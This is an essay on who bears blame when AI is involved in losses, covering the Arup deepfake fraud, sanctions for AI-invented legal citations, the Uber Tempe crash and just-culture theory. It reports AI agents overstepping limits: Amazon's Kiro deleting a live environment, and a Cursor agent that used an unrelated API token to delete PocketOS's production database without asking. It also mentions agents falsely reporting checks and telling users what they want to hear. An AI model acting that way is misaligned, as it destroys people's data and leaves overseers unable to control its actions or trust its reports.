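# Attributing blame in AI-enabled incidents: operators, deployers and model developers

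## Who is involved when AI deceives someone, and what blame means

Artificial intelligence (AI) can copy a person's face and voice well enough to pass on a video call, and businesses use AI systems to answer customers and carry out tasks. Both uses sometimes lead a person to believe something false, act on it and lose money. Several parties could usually have prevented the loss: the person who acted, the organisation that person works for, the company that made the AI, and often a bank. There are five main views on who should be held to account. Some people blame the individual. Others would examine the system around the individual, as "just culture" does in workplaces that treat honest error differently from recklessness. Others would hold responsible the organisation that put the AI into use, or the company that trained it. Economists of law tend to think the loss should fall on whoever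 could have prevented it most cheaply.

### The Arup fraud

The best-known case is that of Arup, a British engineering firm with about 18,000 staff. The South China Morning Post reported that in mid-January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The secrecy made the employee suspicious, according to Fortune (2024). The employee then joined a video conference where the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes, synthetic likenesses that AI software generates from recordings of real people. Over about a week the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office, according to Saunders Law's *Who Is Liable In A Workplace Deepfake Fraud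 Incident?*, and the police had received a report by 29 January.

Saunders Law, a firm of solicitors, describes familiar colleagues discussing the transaction calmly and professionally. Police described a simpler technique. Baron Chan, the officer who briefed the press, said that the criminals had built the fakes from public YouTube video and audio, and that the footage was pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the fraudster ended the meeting on some pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. So the deepfake served only to make the employee trust the messages that followed. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than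 people realize'* (2025), and said that the criminals had not compromised any of the firm's systems.

Arup's published accounts suggest that the company bore most or all of the loss itself. Its *Financial Statements and Reports* for the year to March 2025 lists "fraud incident and associated costs" of £25.4 million for the previous year and nothing for the latest one. The HK$200 million lost was worth about £20 million at the time, so unless the associated costs were very large, Arup got little or nothing back. The note on the fraud mentions no payment from a bank, an insurer or the employee, but it gives no breakdown, so the total could be net of a small recovery. The cost was slightly more than the whole group's profit for the same year, £24.4 million. Trusts own Arup for the benefit of its current and former staff, so the loss ultimately fell on many people who had no part in the payments.

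Almost two years after the fraud, Saunders Law wrote, the police had announced no arrests in the case.

### Two kinds of incident

The word "deceives" covers two situations. In the Arup case, a criminal used AI to deceive a person. In other cases there is no criminal, and the AI system itself gives a false account to its user, the business that runs it, or a third party. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell a customer about a refund rule that does not exist, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software) might report that it has run a safety check when it has not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk.

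Whether a chatbot can "mean" to deceive is a hard question, but most of what follows does not depend on the answer, because the customer who relied on the invented refund rule lost money either way.

Three roles recur in both kinds of incident. The operator is the person using or supervising the AI system, or acting on its output, when the incident happens. (AI companies also use "operator" to mean a business that builds on their models.) The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use and sets its permissions and the rules around it. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model.

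| | A criminal uses AI to deceive | The AI system gives a false account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The employee who acts on the fake call, usually without knowing that AI is involved | The customer who relies on the chatbot, or the employee who supervises the agent |
| Deployer | The criminal | The business that runs the chatbot or agent |
| Developer | The maker of the face- or voice-cloning tool | The company that trained the model |
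| Others | The victim's employer; the banks that sent and received the money | Third parties who relied on the false account; sometimes a bank |

The second row makes the biggest difference. When a shop's chatbot misleads a customer, the customer can complain to the shop, an identifiable business that chose the system and set its rules. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes non-binding statements on English law and new technology, issued a legal statement on AI harms. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises the taskforce's view that a business cannot escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information, and that the developer of a general-purpose model will not usually be liable for downstream harm it could not have foreseen.

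In a deepfake fraud, by contrast, the deployer is the criminal. He is the most to blame, but he is also the least useful party to sue because he is often abroad, unidentified or both. That leaves the employer, the banks and the maker of the cloning tool to dispute responsibility, though none of them intended the fraud. The employer can argue that a bank should have found 15 large payments to five accounts in a week suspicious. The bank can reply that its customer ordered every payment. The British term for tricking a victim into making a payment personally is authorised push payment fraud. The toolmaker, if it can be found, will say that its software has lawful uses and that it did not know about this one.

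Finding the toolmaker may be hard. The Hong Kong government did not say which software the criminals used in the Arup case. Greig later made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, which anyone can download and run, though he did not find the result very convincing. When criminals use free software like this, there may be no company behind it with the knowledge to prevent the fraud or the money to cover the loss.

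Some incidents involve fewer parties who could be blamed. Voice cloning and a fake WhatsApp identity reportedly helped criminals take $108 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank, and about €36 million remained unrecovered, according to International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026). Because the deceived organisation was itself a bank, it had no bank of its own to blame for letting an unusual customer payment through.

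### Cause, censure and payment

"Who is to blame?" combines three questions: what caused the loss, who deserves censure or discipline, and who pays. The Arup case shows why one answer won't do for all three, although people often assume it will.

The loss had several causes. The criminals planned the fraud. Cloning software and public recordings of Arup's executives made the fakes possible. The employee made the transfers, and whatever payment checks Arup had failed to stop them for a week. Five bank accounts were ready to receive the money. If almost any of these had been missing, the loss would probably have been smaller or nothing. Finding another cause does not reduce the role of the others. For example, if it turns out that the banks could have stopped the payments, the employee's part in making them is no smaller.

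Censure is narrower, because it depends on what each party knew and could reasonably have done. The criminals plainly deserve it, but it is much less clear whether the employee does. The employee had doubts, but then saw and heard what appeared to be several colleagues, which many people would have taken as confirmation. Saunders Law suggests that an employee's liability should rise with carelessness, from little or none for a slight lapse, to perhaps part of the loss for ignoring an approval process, to full liability for deliberately disregarding clear protocols after training on deepfakes. This is a sensible way to think about fault, though English courts do not apply it as a formal rule. German labour courts use something close to it. Applying it here would require facts that Arup has not published, such as what the training covered and how many people had to approve a transfer.

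Arup's management blamed the fraud on "an external third party" and, after an independent investigation, called it an isolated incident. Arup's chair at the time, Jerome Frost, wrote in the firm's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) that the attack had prompted "a thorough review of our governance and processes", which suggests that the firm also saw problems to fix in its own arrangements. Neither statement mentions the employee. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reported that the head of Arup's East Asia region stepped down shortly after the fraud, but did not link the two events.

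Arup bore the loss, while the criminals, who most deserved censure, have kept most of the money, as far as anyone knows. Catching them would settle whom to censure but might recover little of the money. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in November 2026 that three people had been charged in the US over a scheme that used deepfake voice and video. Even if the courts convict them, victims will recover only what investigators can trace or what the defendants still own.

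The three questions can have different answers in the second kind of incident too. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, tells boards and senior managers that they remain accountable for all decisions that AI makes on the bank's behalf. This guidance identifies whom the regulator will call in, but it does not settle who must compensate a customer. Solicitors Journal, which quotes the guidance, warns against treating regulatory accountability and legal liability as the same thing.

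### How the law connects fault to payment

An AI system is not a legal person. It cannot own property, make a contract in its own right, owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so any legal responsibility for what it does must fall on a person or an organisation. Courts have some experience of this with older software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Solicitors Journal describes, a fault at a trading platform led automated programs to execute trades at about 250 times the market rate. The platform argued that the contracts rested on a mistake, so the court had to decide whose state of mind counted. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a system whose developers cannot predict its output in detail.

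Liability for negligence means paying for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable loss. This kind of liability therefore follows fault fairly closely. Solicitors Journal points out that, with AI agents, it is hard to say what reasonable care requires when the deployer cannot really predict how the system will behave.

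Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it took reasonable care. This is simpler for victims, who need not prove what went wrong inside the organisation. Critics object that it treats careful and careless companies alike and may discourage useful systems. The most common modern example is product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly counts software and AI systems as products. The directive would not have helped Arup, because it compensates individuals for injury and certain damage to property and data, and does not cover a company's purely financial losses.

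Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the doctrine requires a person who has committed a wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The doctrine does not apply to Arup's own loss, because the money was Arup's. If the employee had carelessly sent away a client's money, the client might have had a claim against Arup without showing that the firm was at fault.

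Contracts can override much of this for the parties who sign them. A developer may cap what it owes a deployer, or a deployer may promise to cover its customers' losses. These terms don't help a victim who signed nothing, and such a victim usually has to rely on negligence or another general rule.

Comparative fault divides a loss among several parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. If a customer loses £100,000 and a court finds the customer 30 per cent at fault and the bank 70 per cent, the customer recovers £70,000. English lawyers call the victim's fault contributory negligence. It can reduce what a careless defendant owes, but a fraudster cannot use it as a defence. The shares of the loss must add up to the whole, even though causal contributions need not. If an observer thinks that an AI system was 40 per cent responsible for a false account, the developer, the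 deployer, an insurer or the person deceived must still bear that 40 per cent of the loss.

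## The case for holding the person at the controls responsible

The first of the five views, the individual framing, is that the operator's act or omission explains the incident and that the operator should answer for it.

People who take this view point out that some jobs consist largely of checking. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, and a manager who approves a payment vouches for the payee. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft, even if the autopilot does nearly all the flying. An AI system cannot owe a duty, so the duty to check stays with the person. Even the view's best-known critic, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of accidents with automated machines, called it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society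 in the same way.

Supporters of this view also predict that people will approve more things without checking them if they face no consequences for doing so. Lawyers offer a rough test, because for more than three years courts have publicly punished those who trusted AI without checking its output.

### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, Peter LoDuca, who had signed the filing, and their firm. Schwartz had tried to check, in a way, by asking the chatbot whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge objected that the lawyers had failed to verify the cases and had stood by them after the court questioned whether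 they existed, not that they had used AI.

The judge needed no new law for this, because under the US federal rules a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Courts have applied the same reasoning ever since. In Daily Journal's summary, lawyers cannot shift the duty to verify onto technology.

Judges have been hard on lawyers' excuses for AI errors. In an Oregon case, three filings contained 23 invented citations and eight false quotations. When the other side pointed out the errors, the lawyer deleted them and refiled without explanation, which the judge called an attempted cover-up. His local counsel said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs. The judge sanctioned the local counsel anyway, because the role requires more than "an OSB number and a signature" (an OSB number is an Oregon lawyer's bar number), according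 to ComplianceHub.Wiki. ComplexDiscovery put the combined sanctions and costs at about $109,700, believed to be the largest total for one lawyer's misuse of AI.

Accepting responsibility for errors seems to help. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

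Other penalties have grown well past the $5,000 in *Mata*. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued a $30,000 fine in March 2026. In Illinois, a court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found the fakes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* attributes the biggest sums to opposing lawyers, who have realised that they can claim payment from the person who failed to check, to cover the hours spent exposing invented cases.

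Courts treat people who represent themselves differently from lawyers when they rely on AI-invented material. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found, or in some entries suspected, that someone had done so. In its entries for late April 2026, people representing themselves mostly received warnings, though some had their filings struck out or their arguments ignored, while several lawyers had to pay between $1,000 and $17,200. This fits well with holding the individual user responsible, since both groups made the same mistake but only the lawyers had accepted a professional duty to check.

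Clients can also suffer from their lawyer's mistakes. Smyth (2026), in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, described an Alabama family who lost a trust dispute when the state's supreme court dismissed their appeal because their lawyer had cited cases that do not exist. The family may be able to sue the lawyer for malpractice, but they had little chance of spotting the error.

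Nobody in these cases has shifted the blame to the company that made the tool. Smyth, who directed her question in Fortune at the lawyer, is general counsel of LexisNexis Legal & Professional, which sells AI research tools to lawyers. Charlotin's database names a LexisNexis product as the tool in two orders from the last days of April 2026, each of which required the lawyer to pay $2,500. Specialist research tools do invent material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent for leading products.

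A judge deciding on sanctions has power over the lawyers, firms and parties in a case, but not over the software company, so sanctions rulings don't show that judges have considered the toolmakers and cleared them. For a court to consider the company's liability, somebody has to sue it, as the insurer Nippon Life did in March 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer* (2026). Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman flood a federal court with meritless filings in an attempt to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described the case in October as still pending, and as among the first to test whether the maker is liable for AI-assisted briefs. The claim rests on an Illinois law against practising law without a licence, so even a win for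 the insurer would not settle who is responsible for invented citations in a licensed lawyer's filings.

The punishments do not seem to have made lawyers check during the first two years. Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about *Mata* when it happened, had expected the publicity to keep lawyers from repeating the mistake, but by May 2025 Charlotin had found 116 cases. Vaquill AI, a legal-software vendor, analysed Charlotin's data in *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) and counted 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he had recorded 100 confirmed and suspected cases by the end of October.

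These are counts of decisions, though, and lawyers' use of AI was growing, so punishment could have made each lawyer more careful even as the total rose. Nobody has measured the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing, which would settle the question.

The number of new cases has recently started to fall. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gave Charlotin's worldwide figures as 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Charlotin, who has logged 2,334 cases and does not think that is very many, largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, toolmakers have done more than judges to reduce the problem. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who has studied these cases, told Bloomberg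 that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. The duty that lawyers accepted is therefore a stronger reason to punish careless ones than any proven effect on their behaviour.

### The Amazon Web Services outage

In each of the next two incidents, which involved no deception, a person was formally in charge of a system that acted on its own.

In mid-December 2025, a system that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of the newspaper's account, AWS treated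 the tool as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had contacted it about the problem, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

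The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources agree that the permissions were too broad. They disagree about which cause to emphasize. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But the engineer would have had to decide to delete it, and according to the newspaper, nobody made that decision.

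"User error" is also an odd name for the fault that Amazon describes, which is a role with excessive permissions. An engineer can fairly be asked to defend letting an agent run unsupervised, but Amazon has not said who set up the role. If the engineer did, the label fits. If an administrator did, or the engineer inherited the role from a standard template, the person at the controls did not make the error that Amazon blamed.

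AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. The Decoder thought this fit poorly with the claim of simple user error. US courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason not to make repairs. The new rule likewise doesn't prove that AWS had been careless, but it is a safeguard that AWS could have imposed earlier and that no single engineer could have imposed on everyone else.

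Amazon also had a commercial reason to keep the blame off Kiro, which it sells by subscription. In March 2026 the company faced similar questions about its shopping website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). CNBC reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document about the outages. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI and that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026). Amazon was still blaming a person, but it was also admitting that its systems should have contained the mistake.

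### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, paid to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

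Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea, the court could later reduce the offence to a misdemeanour.

The driver was convicted, but Uber faced no criminal charge. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor for a neighbouring county, announced that she saw no basis for criminal liability on the company's part. She had taken the case because the local office had a conflict of interest. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

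The conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, strongly support holding Vasquez responsible. Published later in 2019, they gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. The agency also judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

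The board also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its testing, had not supervised its safety drivers effectively, and had done too little about complacency, the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car. Like Amazon, it added a person after an incident that the company or others had blamed on one person.

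### The moral crumple zone

Elish opened her article with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In what she called a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a machine takes the blame for an accident, which protects the machine's reputation. This can happen intentionally or not.

Her other examples come from older industries. In 1979 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers at first blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it, wrongly, from the level in another tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

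The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, illustrates how certification rules can direct blame toward the pilot. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots responded wrongly until the plane hit the sea. Elish noted that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Under that standard, a botched handover cannot count as a failure of the autopilot, so the pilot is the only part of the system left that can have malfunctioned. Research suggests that people handle sudden handovers badly, especially when automation has left them out of practice.

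Blame for the Tempe crash at first fell on the driver. Days afterward, the city's police chief told a reporter that "the Uber would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, the safety board's preliminary report disclosed that Uber's software had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which, press reports suggested, would have stopped the car in time.

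Elish's argument has limits, some of which she set out herself. She was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. She offered the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had months to trace the fault before the story broke. The safety board's final report on Tempe did not attribute the crash to the driver alone, but by then Polk had already decided not to charge the company.

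Amazon's "not AI" explanation sounds much like the behaviour Elish described, where the technology is seen as faultless and the human as the faulty part. But Amazon did not name the engineer, and its statement mentions no discipline. If there was a crumple zone, it protected Kiro's reputation with little visible harm to anyone.

### Whether the operator could have refused

Defenders of the individual framing reply to Elish that nobody forces professionals to rely on a machine they can't check. Someone who uses one anyway, they argue, has knowingly taken the risk.

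The reply works for lawyers. No court makes them use a chatbot, and they can look up whether a case exists in a few minutes without understanding how the chatbot works. This is true even of specialist tools with high error rates, because lawyers can look up those citations too. The duty is less clear for subtler errors, such as a slightly wrong summary of a real case. The American Bar Association's guidance says only that the checking required "will necessarily depend on" the tool and the task, as Vaquill AI points out. The reply is also weaker for local counsel who receive someone else's brief hours before the deadline, although they can still refuse to sign it.

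The argument works only in part for the AWS engineer. Amazon's leaders had set a goal that 80 per cent of developers should use AI for coding every week, and they tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reported that Amazon also steered staff towards Kiro over rival tools that many of them preferred. An engineer could not easily refuse to use the tool, but could probably have refused to let it work unsupervised. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention". How much blame the engineer deserves depends on whether he or she knew how much access the agent had, which Amazon has not disclosed.

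The reply fails for Vasquez because supervising the car was her whole job. She could refuse the machine only by resigning, and Uber would have put someone else in the seat. She could have put her phone away, which is a good reason to hold her responsible for not watching the road, but not for the disabled brakes or the missing second driver, because Uber made those decisions and she could not reverse them.

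## The case for examining the system: just culture

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, and after the Kiro outage, AWS began requiring a second engineer's approval. People who hold the systems framing would have started with changes like these. They think individual errors result mostly from design, workload, rules and missing safeguards, so investigators should examine those and managers should change them. Most of them accept that some people should face discipline, and they use a procedure called "just culture" to decide who.

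### Layers of defence and the trouble with hindsight

The British psychologist James Reason gave the view its standard form in *Human error: models and management* (BMJ, 2000). He argued that a well-run organisation expects people to make mistakes and puts several defences between a mistake and any harm. He compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes briefly line up. Some holes are "active failures", the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, and others are "latent conditions", which designers, managers and rule-writers create and which may go unnoticed for years.

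In the Arup fraud, the employee's trust in a fake video call was an active failure. If the firm's procedures let one person send 15 transfers because of that call, the procedures were a latent condition, which Arup could have found before the fraud. Reason's main practical argument was that nobody can predict who will slip or when, but an organisation can look for latent conditions in advance. He also cited research on aircraft maintenance in which reviewers judged about 90 per cent of quality lapses blameless. That figure comes from one trade and depends on what the reviewers counted as blame. The remaining 10 per cent could still warrant discipline, which Reason did not want to abolish.

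Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, argued in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that reviewers who know the outcome of an accident see a row of ignored warnings, while the person involved saw a few ambiguous signals among many ordinary ones. An investigator should therefore work out why the person's action made sense at the time.

In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care described in real cases. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. This is good evidence that experts cannot simply decide to ignore how things turned out.

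In *Just Culture* (2007), Dekker also argued that who gets to draw the line between honest mistakes and gross negligence matters more than where it is drawn. Most organisations agree that honest mistakes deserve tolerance and gross negligence does not, and they spend their effort on where to draw the line. But the manager who classifies an employee's act may have chosen the staffing level or the software that made the act likely.

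Software engineers applied these ideas to their own failures. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers who contributed to an outage write a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed, and the company promises not to punish them for it. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) sets out a similar routine. Certain events, such as any loss of data, automatically trigger a written review, which contains a timeline, the contributing causes and a list of repairs, each with a named owner. If an engineer typed the wrong command, reviewers go on to ask why the system accepted it.

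### How the procedure sorts conduct

A blameless review offers little guidance on the rare engineer who does deserve punishment. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aircraft maintenance, addressed this in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), a guide for hospital executives. He later simplified his scheme to three kinds of conduct, each with its own response.

| Conduct | Meaning | Response | Example with an AI agent |
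| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | An unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Console the person and fix whatever made the error easy | An engineer pastes the wrong password into a settings file |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose danger the person does not see, or wrongly believes to be justified | Coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut | An engineer approves the agent's requests unread because the last hundred were harmless |
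| Recklessness | A choice to disregard a serious and unjustifiable risk that the person knows about | Discipline | An engineer knows that the agent can delete customers' records and switches off the approval step to save time |

Marx deliberately left the outcome out of the table, so a slip still calls for consolation when it kills a patient, and a reckless act still calls for discipline when it harms nobody. The hard boundary to draw is between at-risk behaviour and recklessness, because the last two engineers would look much the same to an outsider and differ in what they knew.

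Reason's "substitution test" helps when it is hard to establish what someone knew. He took it from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston and included it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The reviewer asks colleagues with similar training and experience whether they would have acted differently in the person's place, with only the information available at the time. If they probably would not have, blaming the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job will do the same.

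Reason placed the substitution test after questions about whether the person intended harm, was under the influence of drink or drugs, or knowingly broke a rule that was workable and easy to understand. The reviewer then considers whether poor training or inexperience might excuse someone who fails the test, and whether someone who passes it has a history of unsafe acts that needs attention.

An obvious weakness of the test is that a whole profession can share a bad habit. Reason's supporters can answer that the profession should then change its practice, and that a shared habit is poor grounds for punishing one unlucky member.

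### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool made by a company of the same name, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when a login credential failed to match, and that it responded by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.

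To do this the agent needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage anywhere in the company's Railway account. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the production data and its recent backups were gone. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

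On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

At least eight safeguards could have prevented the loss or limited it, and no single party controlled them all.

| Safeguard | Its state on 24 April | Who controlled it |
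| --- | --- | --- |
| A key that fits the job | The key gave access to the whole account | Railway designed the keys; PocketOS created this one |
| Keeping the key out of the agent's reach | The key sat in a file the agent could read | PocketOS |
| Human approval of each command | On by default in Cursor, but users can switch it off; PocketOS's setting is unknown | Cursor and PocketOS |
| Rules against destructive actions | Present, but only as written instructions to the model | Cursor and PocketOS |
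| A model that stops and asks | The agent went ahead without asking | Anthropic |
| A confirmation or delay before deletion | Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay; its API had none | Railway |
| Backups that survive the deletion | The deletion made Railway's backups unavailable to the customer; PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | Railway and PocketOS |
| A quick route to recovery | Crane had no answer after more than 30 hours | Railway |

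The parties disagree about some rows. Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited at all. In the Railway blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that keys could be limited to as little as a single project. But he conceded that the steps for creating a key did not make this option obvious, and that the easiest path produced a key with more access than the work required. Both accounts therefore support the same repair.

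Cursor's part is harder to assess. Its documentation page *Agent Security* tells users to review every terminal command and never to use the mode that skips all safety checks. An October 2025 version of the page already required approval by default. If PocketOS had left the approval step on, a person must have approved the command, and if it had switched the step off, it had accepted a risk that Cursor warned about. ICAEW, the English accountancy body, wrote that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing about the deletion, which suggests that the agent was running without approvals, though neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed this.

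### How the parties responded

On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through its API now wait 48 hours, so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip". The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each key's access level clearer. But its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a key that had full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

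Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and said he would address the question of the model's responsibility separately. He demanded five changes, all from vendors, including confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself and an end to treating written instructions as the only safety layer. He said he had contacted lawyers, and he continued to use AI every day.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement by the time the company got its data back.

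Railway recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware. It keeps separate copies offsite in case a data centre fails, and on Sunday it restored the database within 30 minutes of Cooper speaking to Crane. Most of the delay came from the time it took to reach somebody who could start the recovery.

Outsiders who classified the incident also disagreed. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. Cooper emphasised the customer's role, and Crane emphasised the vendors'. Dekker's question about who draws the line applies here because everyone who drew one either had a stake in the result or worked only from a summary.

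### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had not checked. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". The reply made the story famous, and Crane presented it as the agent "on the record". It is natural to read it as an admission that the agent knew the rules and broke them.

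A language model, however, writes such an answer after the event, based on the conversation. Here the conversation included an angry owner and a question that presumed wrongdoing. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* made this point and added that AI agents tend to tell users what they appear to want. The answer may match the actual cause of the deletion, but the way the model works doesn't guarantee this.

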